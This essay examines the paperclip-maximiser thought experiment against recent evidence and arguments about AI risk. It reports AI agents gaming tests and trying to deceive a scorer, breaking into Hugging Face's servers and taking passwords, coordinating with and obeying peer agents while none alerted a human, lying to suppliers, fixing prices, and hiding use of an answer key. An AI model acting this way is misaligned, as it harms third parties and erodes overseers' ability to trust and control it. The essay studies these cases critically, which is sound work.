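Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, accepted part of the criticism. He apologised for sloppy parts of the blog post announcing the results, and revised it to make clear that the measure covers only the share of error that comes from variance, not how total error changes or how consistent a model is when it succeeds. According to the post on Anthropic's alignment blog, the researchers mainly wanted to know what errors look like, not how frequent they are. That is reasonable to measure, but predictions about dangerous AI have to take account of both.

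*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments may not support the conclusion even on the researchers' own definition, because a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the particular models could explain the same results.

A more basic problem is that the researchers could measure errors only against answers they already knew. An AI that hid its aims and answered every exam question correctly would have no error to divide up. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the "Hot Mess" paper more or less rules out such AIs by assumption.

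The experiments build on an earlier essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. One objection to the essay is that people don't need to be single-minded to get things done. They build roads and helicopters, which are very unlikely to appear by accident, while pursuing a muddle of other goals. An AI that was good at bringing about outcomes could likewise be dangerous without being single-minded. This objection seems right, and it fits the production web better than the paperclip maximiser, since a firm can expand for years under managers who disagree about almost everything.

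The measure also misses cases where a model does exactly what its instructions reward, but the instructions leave something out. If the target is profit, the measure would not count it as an error if the model cheated its suppliers to earn more.

### Do models try hard enough?

The imagined AI that wanted only a million paperclips kept recounting them for ever, but real models have tended to check too little. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests in which models had to build one high tower, or two of equal height, from at most five blocks. Most models didn't make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was part of a larger job. The models tested are now old, and developers have since worked hard on getting models to finish long tasks.

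Some newer models stick to a goal more persistently than people do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a test in which participants could drop their current goal for a better alternative. The average persistence score was 3.2 for people, 4.6 for GPT-5 and 2.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched goals in only 10 of 40 runs, and never more than once per run, so the researchers couldn't calculate a score for it.

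This kind of persistence doesn't make a model a maximiser. A paperclip maximiser would abandon a half-built wire works at once if it expected to make more clips by buying a steelworks. A model that keeps building the wire works because it has already started is behaving more like an ordinary human manager.

Other researchers tested whether models would put their own survival ahead of a task. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation in which agents had to travel north. Nearly all models did so when the route was safe. When the route crossed lethal poison, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the task a third of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always did. Four models had the same score, which suggests that there were few runs.

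The paper presents this as evidence of a survival instinct, but the result doesn't support Bostrom's argument. In his account, an agent stays alive because it must do so to finish its task. The models that refused to cross gave up their task to stay alive. A maximiser that had to go north would cross the poison, as the larger models did, if this gave it any chance of arriving. The paper also notes that some models may have treated the danger as real and others as part of a strategic game.

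### A vending machine with simulated customers

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave models a task closer to running a paperclip business. Their company, Andon Labs, built a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine. The model starts with 500 dollars, pays a fee of 2 dollars a day, orders goods by email, sets prices and tells an assistant program when to restock. Customers buy less when prices are high, and purchases also vary with the weather and the day of the week. To make money, the model has to respond to what customers want.

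Each of the nine models did five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of 2,218 dollars in cash and stock, and o3-mini with 907. The only person who tried the task spent five hours on it, without preparation, and finished with 844 dollars. Several models lost money on average, including GPT-4o, which ended with 335 dollars.

Some runs failed badly, which the averages don't show. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated a delivery as having arrived when it hadn't, failed to restock the machine and decided to close the business. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Every model failed in some runs, and Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when a model's memory filled up.

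In Claude's best run, the model mistakenly ordered new goods when the machine ran low instead of using the ones it already had in storage, so its stockpile kept growing. The scoring didn't discourage this. Backlund and Petersson counted unsold goods at their wholesale price, so an agent that spent 117 dollars on 60 cans of Red Bull had 117 dollars less in cash and 117 dollars more in stock. Its score stayed the same even if nobody drank them. National accounts treat unsold goods in much the same way. Backlund and Petersson attributed the stockpile to mismanagement, and nothing suggests that accumulating cans was the model's goal.

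Andon Labs later made a second, harder version of the task. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs the business for a full simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. The score is now the money balance, so money spent on unsold cans lowers it.

### Better shopkeepers, worse trading partners

Newer models rarely seem to struggle to stay in business. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 turned its $500 into about $8,000 on average over five runs, and Gemini 3 Pro made a little under $5,500. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* reported averages over six runs of each model, and four "arena" games in which the three models ran competing machines at the same location.

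| Model | Balance when alone | Balance in the arena | How it deceived suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Hid duplicate shipments, as a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Invented past prices and misrepresented agreed terms |

Only GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-6 Sol when running the machine alone, with 15,515 dollars.

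These models have not turned into paperclip maximisers. They pursue money because they are instructed to make as much of it as they can, and they make it by selling things that customers will buy. But they also save money at other people's expense. Claude World, a website that summarised the Opus 4.6 results, quotes the model's review of its year, which listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars. The model had also falsely told a supplier that it didn't buy from competitors, and got a 40 per cent discount.

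In the arena, Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its rivals to fix prices, and the price of a bottle of water rose to 3 dollars. Such a cartel produces too little, unlike the paperclip maximiser, which produces too much. In the earlier example, where paperclips cost 0.20 dollars each to make, competing sellers would cut the price to 0.20 dollars and sell 800 a week. If they agreed to charge the monopoly price of 0.60 dollars, they would sell only 400.

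Price-fixing has varied from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less than earlier models had, but also made less money. It found no sign of the deceptive or power-seeking conduct observed in those earlier models. A few weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to propose fixing prices, and that it also lied to a supplier about a competing offer. None of the three models in the September test colluded.

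Deceiving suppliers has been more persistent. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke truces with its competitors and ignored refunds while setting a record score. Opus 4.8 is the exception among the models described here, and it earned less. Skill at running the business probably affects earnings more than honesty does, since Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers and still earned less than Opus 5. But if honesty does reduce earnings, firms in a competitive economy would be tempted to choose less honest software.

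Fable 5 also came close to what Bostrom meant by an instrumental goal. It planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, so that it could control the competitor's supplies and dictate its prices. Nobody had asked it for control over anyone, but control would have helped it make money. The plan shows that a language model can see the usefulness of power without an explicit hint, at least in a business setting where human managers have long made similar plans. One plan by one model is not enough to establish that most goals lead to power-seeking, which is what the theorems try to do.

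Recent models can still struggle to run a larger operation. In *AutoVend* (2026), each model manages a network of vending machines supplied from a shared warehouse, and has to pay and wait for every restocking trip. Four of the five models did worse than a simple program that followed fixed stock-control rules. A firm evidently doesn't need much intelligence to match its stock to what people buy.

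The simulated customers make these results hard to apply to real shops. In the original *Vending-Bench*, sales depend on price, variety, weather and the calendar, but not on how the shop has treated anyone. A customer who was refused a refund would be as likely to come back as one who got it, so a model would lose no later sales by refusing. A real shop that never gave refunds would lose some regulars, and a supplier who caught it lying could cut it off or sue.

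The models may also have treated the simulation as a game. Many honest people bluff at poker, and a model that can tell it is in a simulation might similarly lie to an imaginary supplier but not to a real one. But a model that can't reliably tell the difference might lie in real business too. Only a test in a shop with real customers could show which is closer to the truth.

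## What deployed AI systems have done

In early 2025, Anthropic opened a shop with real customers and put Claude in charge of it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing but had not yet deployed broke into another company's real computers.

Four questions help to show how far each system resembled Bostrom's AI:

1. Did it pursue one goal?
2. Was the goal open-ended, so that more was always better?
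3. Did it gather resources to pursue the goal?
4. Did it disregard what people wanted?

The answer to all four questions is yes for the paperclip maximiser. ACCO Brands, which seeks profit rather than paperclips, differs only on the last question. A system for which only the first three answers are yes may therefore be no different from an ordinary business.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in the company's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. Claude, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers over the office messaging system. Andon Labs, which also built the simulated vending machines, restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler. Claudius's instructions were to make a profit by selling popular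 products, to avoid going bankrupt, and not to order far more than about 30 of anything.

Claudius was good at finding things people asked for, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. When an employee jokingly requested a tungsten cube, a small and very heavy block of metal, others wanted one too, and Claudius began to offer what it called "specialty metal items". Customers had asked for the cubes, although a fridge full of them looks like the work of a maximiser.

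Claudius was much worse at setting prices. It quoted prices for the cubes without finding out what they cost, and sold some at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the drink was free, and didn't change the price when a customer pointed this out.

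Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It gave 25 per cent off to Anthropic employees, who by one employee's estimate made up 99 per cent of its customers. On an item bought for 8 dollars and priced at 10, that discount turns a 2-dollar profit into a 50-cent loss. Claudius agreed that the policy made little sense and announced an end to discount codes, but brought them back within days. It also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. The shop lost money, and its value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of cubes that it then priced below what it had paid.

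### Too eager to please

Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave in so easily because it was trained to be a helpful assistant. It gave people what they wanted whether or not they would pay for it, which is close to the reverse of a paperclip maximiser making things regardless of whether anyone wants them.

That can also lead to too much production. In the earlier example, paperclips cost 0.20 dollars each to make, and customers would take 1,000 a week if they were free. A shopkeeper who could never refuse a discount might give away all 1,000 and lose 200 dollars a week. The last 200 clips would go to people who valued them at less than they cost to make. Unlike a maximiser, the shop would stop at 1,000, because nobody would want another clip even for nothing, and it would stop sooner if it ran out of money.

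Claudius's nominal goal was open-ended, since no amount of profit was enough. But it gave up profit whenever somebody pressed it, so it was pursuing at least one other thing. It let resources go instead of gathering them, and it paid too much attention to what people wanted, at least when they asked for a bargain. Some of its behaviour fitted no goal. It spent a night and a morning claiming to be human, and promised to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. That looks more like the incoherence Hägele and colleagues describe than a hidden aim.

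### Procedures, a chief executive and two more cities

Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, compare suppliers online and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also instructed it to check costs and delivery times before quoting either. Prices rose, waits got longer, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes and remarks that it had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy.

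Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money despite Cash, and points out that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and so shared many of the same weaknesses. Firms that replace both their managers and their staff with one model could have the same problem, whatever the model's biases are.

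Cash came closest to sounding like a maximiser. It set a revenue target of 15,000 dollars for the quarter and told Claudius to "build the empire". The shop did expand to New York and London, but it did so because Anthropic's staff there felt left out. Claudius still had to check with a person before every purchase. On some nights, it and Cash exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" instead of working on the business.

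Customers could still fool the improved shopkeeper, Claudius. It accepted an unsupported claim about a staff vote and announced that a man named Mihir was the new chief executive. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that employee a job as security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It backed down when another employee said it had no authority to hire anyone.

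The models that ran Project Vend's office shop were generous, while some later Claude models withheld refunds and lied to suppliers in simulated shops. The office shop's customers were also real people who argued back. Either the older models or the real customers could explain the contrast, so Project Vend doesn't show whether a newer model would cheat a real supplier.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

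OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness and bring back hidden data as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran the test without some of the safeguards it applies for customers. Each agent was supposed to work alone, with no access to the internet.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Two of them work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95 per cent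 of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords, private code and a limited amount of internal data.

The trouble began with tasks that probably had no solution. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

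Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without doing the task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to pass this check by deception, although OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that this work did nothing to improve their scores.

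Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal solutions. They examined the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned the scorer, 89 mentioned solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 showed a broader interest in getting hold of shared computers or passwords. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. An AI system did this sorting, and the investigators didn't have time to check it carefully. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. In both accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face's computers as a means of getting a pass mark.

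### How much like a paperclip maximiser?

The pass mark was a proxy for hacking ability, which OpenAI wanted to measure. The agents pursued the mark in ways that would have made it useless for that purpose. To that extent, the case resembles the paperclip maximiser thought experiment.

But an agent could pass each task only once, so its goal had a limit. The agents were more like Bostrom's AI that wants only a million paperclips and keeps recounting them. They had their answers early but kept working because they doubted that the scorer would accept them. Their doubt was larger and more reasonable than that AI's, though it was mistaken.

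At least one agent also behaved as the arithmetic for limited goals predicts. It planned an experiment on the scorer that might have helped its own task and would have informed the others. It dropped the plan after estimating that the experiment had a less than 5 per cent chance of helping it and a more than 20 per cent chance of ruining its attempt. An agent with no upper limit on what it could gain might have gone ahead.

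Other agents did take such risks, but to benefit the group. Some agreed to experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, often after deciding that they had little chance of passing anyway. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this. The agents seem to have had several aims, including passing, helping what they called their "peers", and following orders from other agents that had no authority to give them.

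The systems gathered resources such as passwords, internet access and control over servers. OpenAI writes that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and pursued whatever might be useful to the group. Of everything they did, acquiring these resources most resembles instrumental convergence, because nobody had told them to do it. There is no sign that they wanted unlimited computers or were trying to maximise production of anything.

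The agents usually knew what people wanted and usually went ahead anyway. Under the instructions, only the intended weakness counted, and many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One acknowledged this and continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

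A few agents refused to take part in the attack. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it judged that the email would be manipulative, although the agent was probably helping to break into the company's servers at the time.

The message board also looks a little like Alexander's pointless economy. The agents divided up the work, built tools for each other and organised large projects, though no human wanted the product. But hardly any of them traded. They mostly gave their work away, and they could do this because OpenAI had given each agent a budget of computing power in advance. Unlike Claudius, which had to find customers or go bankrupt, these agents could go on for days without serving anyone. They still depended on people for that budget, and OpenAI could end the activity by stopping the runs.

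### A freak accident or a warning?

OpenAI's own documents contain both readings of the incident. The technical report calls it an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent agents and distracting messages. On this reading, the agents were cheating on a badly designed test. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But OpenAI's summary calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last warning shot we get.

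The best evidence for the milder reading is an experiment that OpenAI ran afterwards. When its models took ExploitGym with the instructions and software that customers use, their tendency to break into other systems could fall to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. As a crude estimate, the same reduction in July would have meant about seven attackers instead of 700. That would still be too many, but seven might never have found each other. These results are preliminary, though, and come from the company responsible.

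The behaviour had been developing for two months, which counts against its being a freak accident. In early May, an agent in training was working on a spreadsheet that referred to files it couldn't reach, and it tried to break through OpenAI's controls to get them. The task was ordinary office work, and customers also ask for things that turn out to be impossible. Within days, other agents were leaving each other messages. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. Wijk and colleagues add that agents from other companies have set up similar message boards.

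Training had also rewarded this conduct. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer it was working on, changed the time and received full credit. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on.

The milder reading explains why so many agents joined in at once, but not why they were inclined to. Training is the most likely cause of that inclination, as Anthropic suspects it was in the shop. Neither the model that gave away tungsten cubes after learning to please nor the one that broke into a company after learning to pass tests by any means needed a strange final goal like making paperclips.

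### What two cases can and cannot show

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents can take resources no one offered them, and that they don't need a science-fiction motive to do so. A single case is weak evidence of how often this happens, and the rate depends heavily on which agents one counts. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5 per cent of them took part in the attack. But of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

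It would be safer to treat the 700 attackers as one observation, or perhaps two, than as 700 separate ones. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, and they were reading each other's messages.

Cases also become public because something odd happened in them, and uneventful deployments rarely get long published investigations. Anthropic reported on its own model, in its own office, with customers who enjoyed trying to trick it. Outsiders investigated OpenAI's case, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The agents went on to break into more of OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. The investigators had six days on site and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the records. They say they can't rule out that it misled them.

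We don't know where the agents would have stopped, which is the most important gap in comparing them with the paperclip maximiser. Many of their runs ended suddenly on 12 July before the agents could finish, and the investigators couldn't establish why. An experimenter could test whether such agents only wanted to pass by telling them that they had passed, leaving them with their remaining budget and access, and watching whether they stopped. Nobody can try this with the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI has deactivated it and even its own researchers can't access it.

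## How the example is used in arguments about AI risk

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Scott Alexander used the attack to defend the paperclip maximiser story. Some commentators had played the incident down because the agents were trying to pass a test, as OpenAI had told them to. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander replied that the paperclip maximiser was also "only doing what it was told". He wrote that the story had become "something of a whipping boy" in AI safety circles over the past five years, and that only some of the criticism was fair.

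By itself, the story supports only the claim that such an AI is possible. Writers who claim more than this need other evidence, and the kind of evidence depends on how they think the AI got the goal of making paperclips.

### The careless order

Newspapers usually present the example as a story about someone giving an AI a bad instruction. The journalist Mark O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, describes an AI that works for a stationery company and has orders to maximise production. He concludes that even trivial instructions could end in apocalypse. The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, likewise blames a poorly thought-out prompt. His title refers to the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then couldn't eat. The game *Universal Paperclips* helped to spread this version. Business Insider,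 in *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips*, said the game showed why AI could be a huge danger.

This reading needs no exotic assumptions about machines, since incomplete targets already cause trouble. It also suggests an obvious remedy, giving better orders. A buyer could ask for 10,000 clips by Friday for no more than 2,000 dollars, and tell the AI to check with her before doing anything unusual. An earlier version of the LessWrong entry proposed a more ambitious remedy of the same kind, stating that a safe AI would need either an explicit statement of human values or both the ability and the goal to work them out.

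Yudkowsky thinks this is the wrong lesson. The forum thread *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* discusses an October 2022 Twitter exchange in which he called the careless-order reading "exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about" and its lesson "false and not valuable". This baffled the person who started the thread, who had seen the example in Bostrom's book, popular videos and a well-known introduction to AI risk. Another member asked why Yudkowsky had waited a decade to complain when he had a popular blog and believed he was trying to save the world.

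### A goal that nobody chose

In Yudkowsky's reading, the goal is an accident of training, and the "paperclips" are tiny shapes that happen to satisfy it and have no value to anyone.

Suppose a firm trains an AI to run its paperclip plant. A camera watches the bin at the end of the line, and the AI gets a high mark whenever the picture shows a full bin. The firm wants the AI's goal to be filling orders. But an AI whose only goal was to produce pictures of full bins would earn the same marks, as long as filling the bin was the only way to get the picture. A much more capable version might find a more efficient way. It could build billions of microscopic bins, each with a few specks of metal in front of its own lens, even though nobody had ordered the specks or could use them.

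Rewriting the orders would not help here, because the AI could understand a new order perfectly and obey it only as long as obeying kept producing the pictures. A forum essay, *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, claims that however precise our wording, nobody knows how to ask for ten paperclips without causing a massacre. The essay is right that precise wording is not enough, but a massacre would follow only if the AI had an unwanted goal and enough power to act on it.

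The firm would instead have to change what training rewards, or test the AI in situations where a picture shows a full bin but the bin is not full. It might also try to find the goal by examining the network's internals. If none of these methods is reliable enough, the remaining remedy is not to build the more capable version.

Alexander mentions a small real example from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 while answering about 5 per cent of unrelated questions, apparently because training had rewarded calculator use. Nobody chose this useless habit, but nothing suggests that the model would have sought more computers to do more sums. The example supports the claim that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted, but not the further claim that a stronger AI would pursue such a thing on a vast scale.

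### How Yudkowsky and Soares put it in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on the second reading. Soares told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that creating a superintelligence, which he defined as an AI better than the best human at every mental task, would most likely kill everyone on Earth.

Their argument starts from how developers make AI. Engineers decide what each part of ordinary software does, but developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well. *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview with Soares, discusses the "alien drives" that could emerge from this process.

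*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares training an AI with evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and they went on to invent sucralose, a sweetener with almost no energy. On this view, an AI's makers should expect its mature tastes to be about as far from what they intended as sucralose is from energy-rich food. The book's *Resources for Chapter 5* lists objections that the chapter tries to answer, such as the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover that it ought to help people flourish.

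In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky and Soares, call for "a sufficiently aggressive policy response" from governments because they believe that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. They also think a superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals. The paperclip story can make that outcome easier to picture, but estimating how likely it is requires evidence about training.

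The book's bluntness is partly deliberate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the authors' institute thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and might respond to a clear one, while more moderate campaigners think caution keeps them on good terms with industry and government. Both sides believe what they say and also think it is good publicity.

### Wouldn't a clever AI know better?

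An AI clever enough to take over the world should also know that nobody wants a planet full of paperclips. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Carl Franzen (2026) goes further and argues that any AI able to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value human survival.

The usual reply is that an AI could understand a goal without caring about it. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten points out that people know evolution "designed" them to leave as many surviving children as possible, yet very few organise their lives around it. Readers of the newsletter Understanding AI had the same argument about whether a competent AI would obsess over paperclips.

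The reply shows that Franzen's conclusion doesn't follow from intelligence alone, but not that an AI won't care, since developers can also train a model to act on what people mean, and often succeed. The objection is therefore quite strong against the careless-order reading, because a model that understands what its user meant and acts on it won't ruin her over something she left out. The objection is much weaker against Yudkowsky's reading, in which the AI knows exactly what its makers hoped for.

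There is some evidence that a model can know the rules and break them. Alexander describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos came across an answer key. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words showed the model working out how to hide what it had done. Such translations may be inaccurate, and one case is little evidence of how common this is. But the model's behaviour is hard to explain as a failure to understand what the testers wanted.

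Franzen also argues that people could fight a hostile AI with other powerful AIs that were on their side. That would work only if developers had managed to give some of those AIs the right goals. He worries more about people using AI to hurt each other, a danger the paperclip story leaves out.

### Would literal-minded machines fail early?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that a system has to prove reliable in small jobs before anybody trusts it with big ones, so one without common sense should never gain control of something like the world's steel supply. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the clips, and its makers would promptly switch it off and redesign it.

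In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's former institute in Oxford, argued that developers usually improve a system's abilities and its goals together, because an able system that does the wrong thing is no use to them. He wanted much better analysis of the classic arguments before people treated AI as the most important problem.

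This seems right about faults that show up in small jobs. Claude's office shop gave away its stock, lost money and got new procedures, without much harm to anyone. The camera in the paperclip plant is a harder case. The AI whose goal is the picture passes every small test without deception, because at that stage filling the bin is the best way to get the picture. A model that can detect tests might also behave well until they end. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that deception is a more serious concern than literal-mindedness, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

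Early failures also help only if somebody acts on them. OpenAI had weeks of warning before July, and its agents still got out. *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026), TDWI's guide for people who work with data, explains that people can clean up after a weak system with the wrong objective, but have less time to correct one that can plan, gather resources and resist interference. The objection is therefore strongest where customers suffer from a fault immediately and can return the product, and weaker inside a laboratory, where the developer is the only customer.

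### Do language models want anything?

Bostrom wrote in 2003, long before chatbots. Andrew Brown's *Screaming in a windowless van* reports an argument by a blogger with experience in the field that the example describes an older kind of AI, one trained by reinforcement learning. This training rewards a system for good results and, over millions of attempts, strengthens the choices that led to them. A system rewarded for each paperclip could fairly be said to want paperclips. But the blogger argues that this training works well only in small worlds such as chess and video games, because a bigger world needs far more data and time. Language models instead learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote.

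If so, they should pick up a jumble of human-like aims instead of one number to maximise. *AI as Social Technology* takes a similar view. It describes language models as both very good statistical models of human language and a new force in the world, and gives little weight to stories of paperclip maximisers remaking the galaxy.

Alexander accepts that early language models were mostly imitators, but thinks this reduced the risk only temporarily. Companies wanted agents that could finish long jobs, so they also trained models on tasks such as coding and hacking and rewarded success. He expects this training to teach a model to want success at its current task, to repeat whatever earned rewards before, and to gain abilities that would make it more successful in general. The first two effects match the behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the model that kept adding 1 and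 1. The third is more speculative, although the agents did collect passwords that might be useful later.

The claim that reward training works only in small worlds therefore now looks wrong. But the point about mixed aims still holds. The agents in July had several aims rather than a single number to maximise, and the experiments on incoherence also count against a single fixed aim. Such systems can still do harm, since a group of agents with muddled aims broke into another company.

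### Does counting goals tell us anything?

One argument for AI risk is that a goal picked up in training will almost certainly be a bad one, because only a tiny fraction of all possible goals involve people living well. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn.

Suppose a network is trained on a large set of labelled emails and then sorts ten new ones into spam and not spam. There are 1,024 ways to label the ten, all compatible with the training data, and only one is entirely right. If training picked evenly among them, the network would label about five emails correctly. Real spam filters do far better, so training evidently doesn't pick evenly.

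An argument can't move straight from "most goals are bad" to "this AI's goal is probably bad", but this doesn't show that training favours good goals. A spam filter that does well on new emails has learned what scores well on emails. In the paperclip plant, an AI that cares about orders and an AI that cares about pictures would both score well, on new orders as well as old ones. Predicting which one the firm will get requires knowing which kinds of goal training produces most easily, and nobody yet knows this in any detail.

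Pope also rejects the comparison with evolution. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, he answers the worry about unwanted goals by saying, roughly, not to reward AIs for bad actions. A reader asked what would happen if somebody did, and OpenAI has since done so by accident in the timestamp exercise. Pope's advice is good, but developers can follow it only when they notice the bad action.

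*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects instead that Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story that no observation could refute. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the answer, since all three work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs. The objection is partly right, because experiments are pointless if bad behaviour confirms the theory and good behaviour is dismissed as a model biding its time. But parts of the theory are testable. Researchers can train a model with a known flaw in its rewards and see what it pursues in an unfamiliar setting. If such models kept pursuing what their makers intended, that would count against the book.

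### Are corporations paperclip maximisers?

Two science-fiction writers used the example politically in December 2017. Charles Stross, in a talk called *Dude, you broke the future!*, described corporations as old, slow AIs. He called Tesla a battery maximiser, reasoning that an electric car is a battery with wheels and seats. Ted Chiang, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, discussed Elon Musk's story of an AI that covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang noted that this AI grows exponentially and destroys its competitors, as every technology start-up would like to do. In his view, such an AI and a corporation both lack insight, the ability to notice that what they are doing is wrong.

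The comparison illustrates harm without malice well. The ordinary paperclip firm described earlier sells 400 clips a week, and from these its customers gain 80 dollars and the firm makes 160. If each clip also did a dollar's worth of damage to people downstream of the factory, the weekly damage would be 400 dollars, and the town would be better off without the firm even though every customer was satisfied.

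The comparison with corporations works badly for production that nobody wants. If people stopped buying paperclips, the firm would stop making them and the damage would end. Under the same assumptions, the AI that counts every clip makes 1,250 a week, 750 of which cause damage without reaching a customer. Stross himself compared a corporation's need for money with a mammal's need to breathe. Nearly all of that money has to come from buyers, lenders or taxpayers, who can refuse to pay. A boycott, a pollution tax or a bankruptcy court can therefore stop a corporation, but none of them would stop a maximiser that owned its own mines and power stations.

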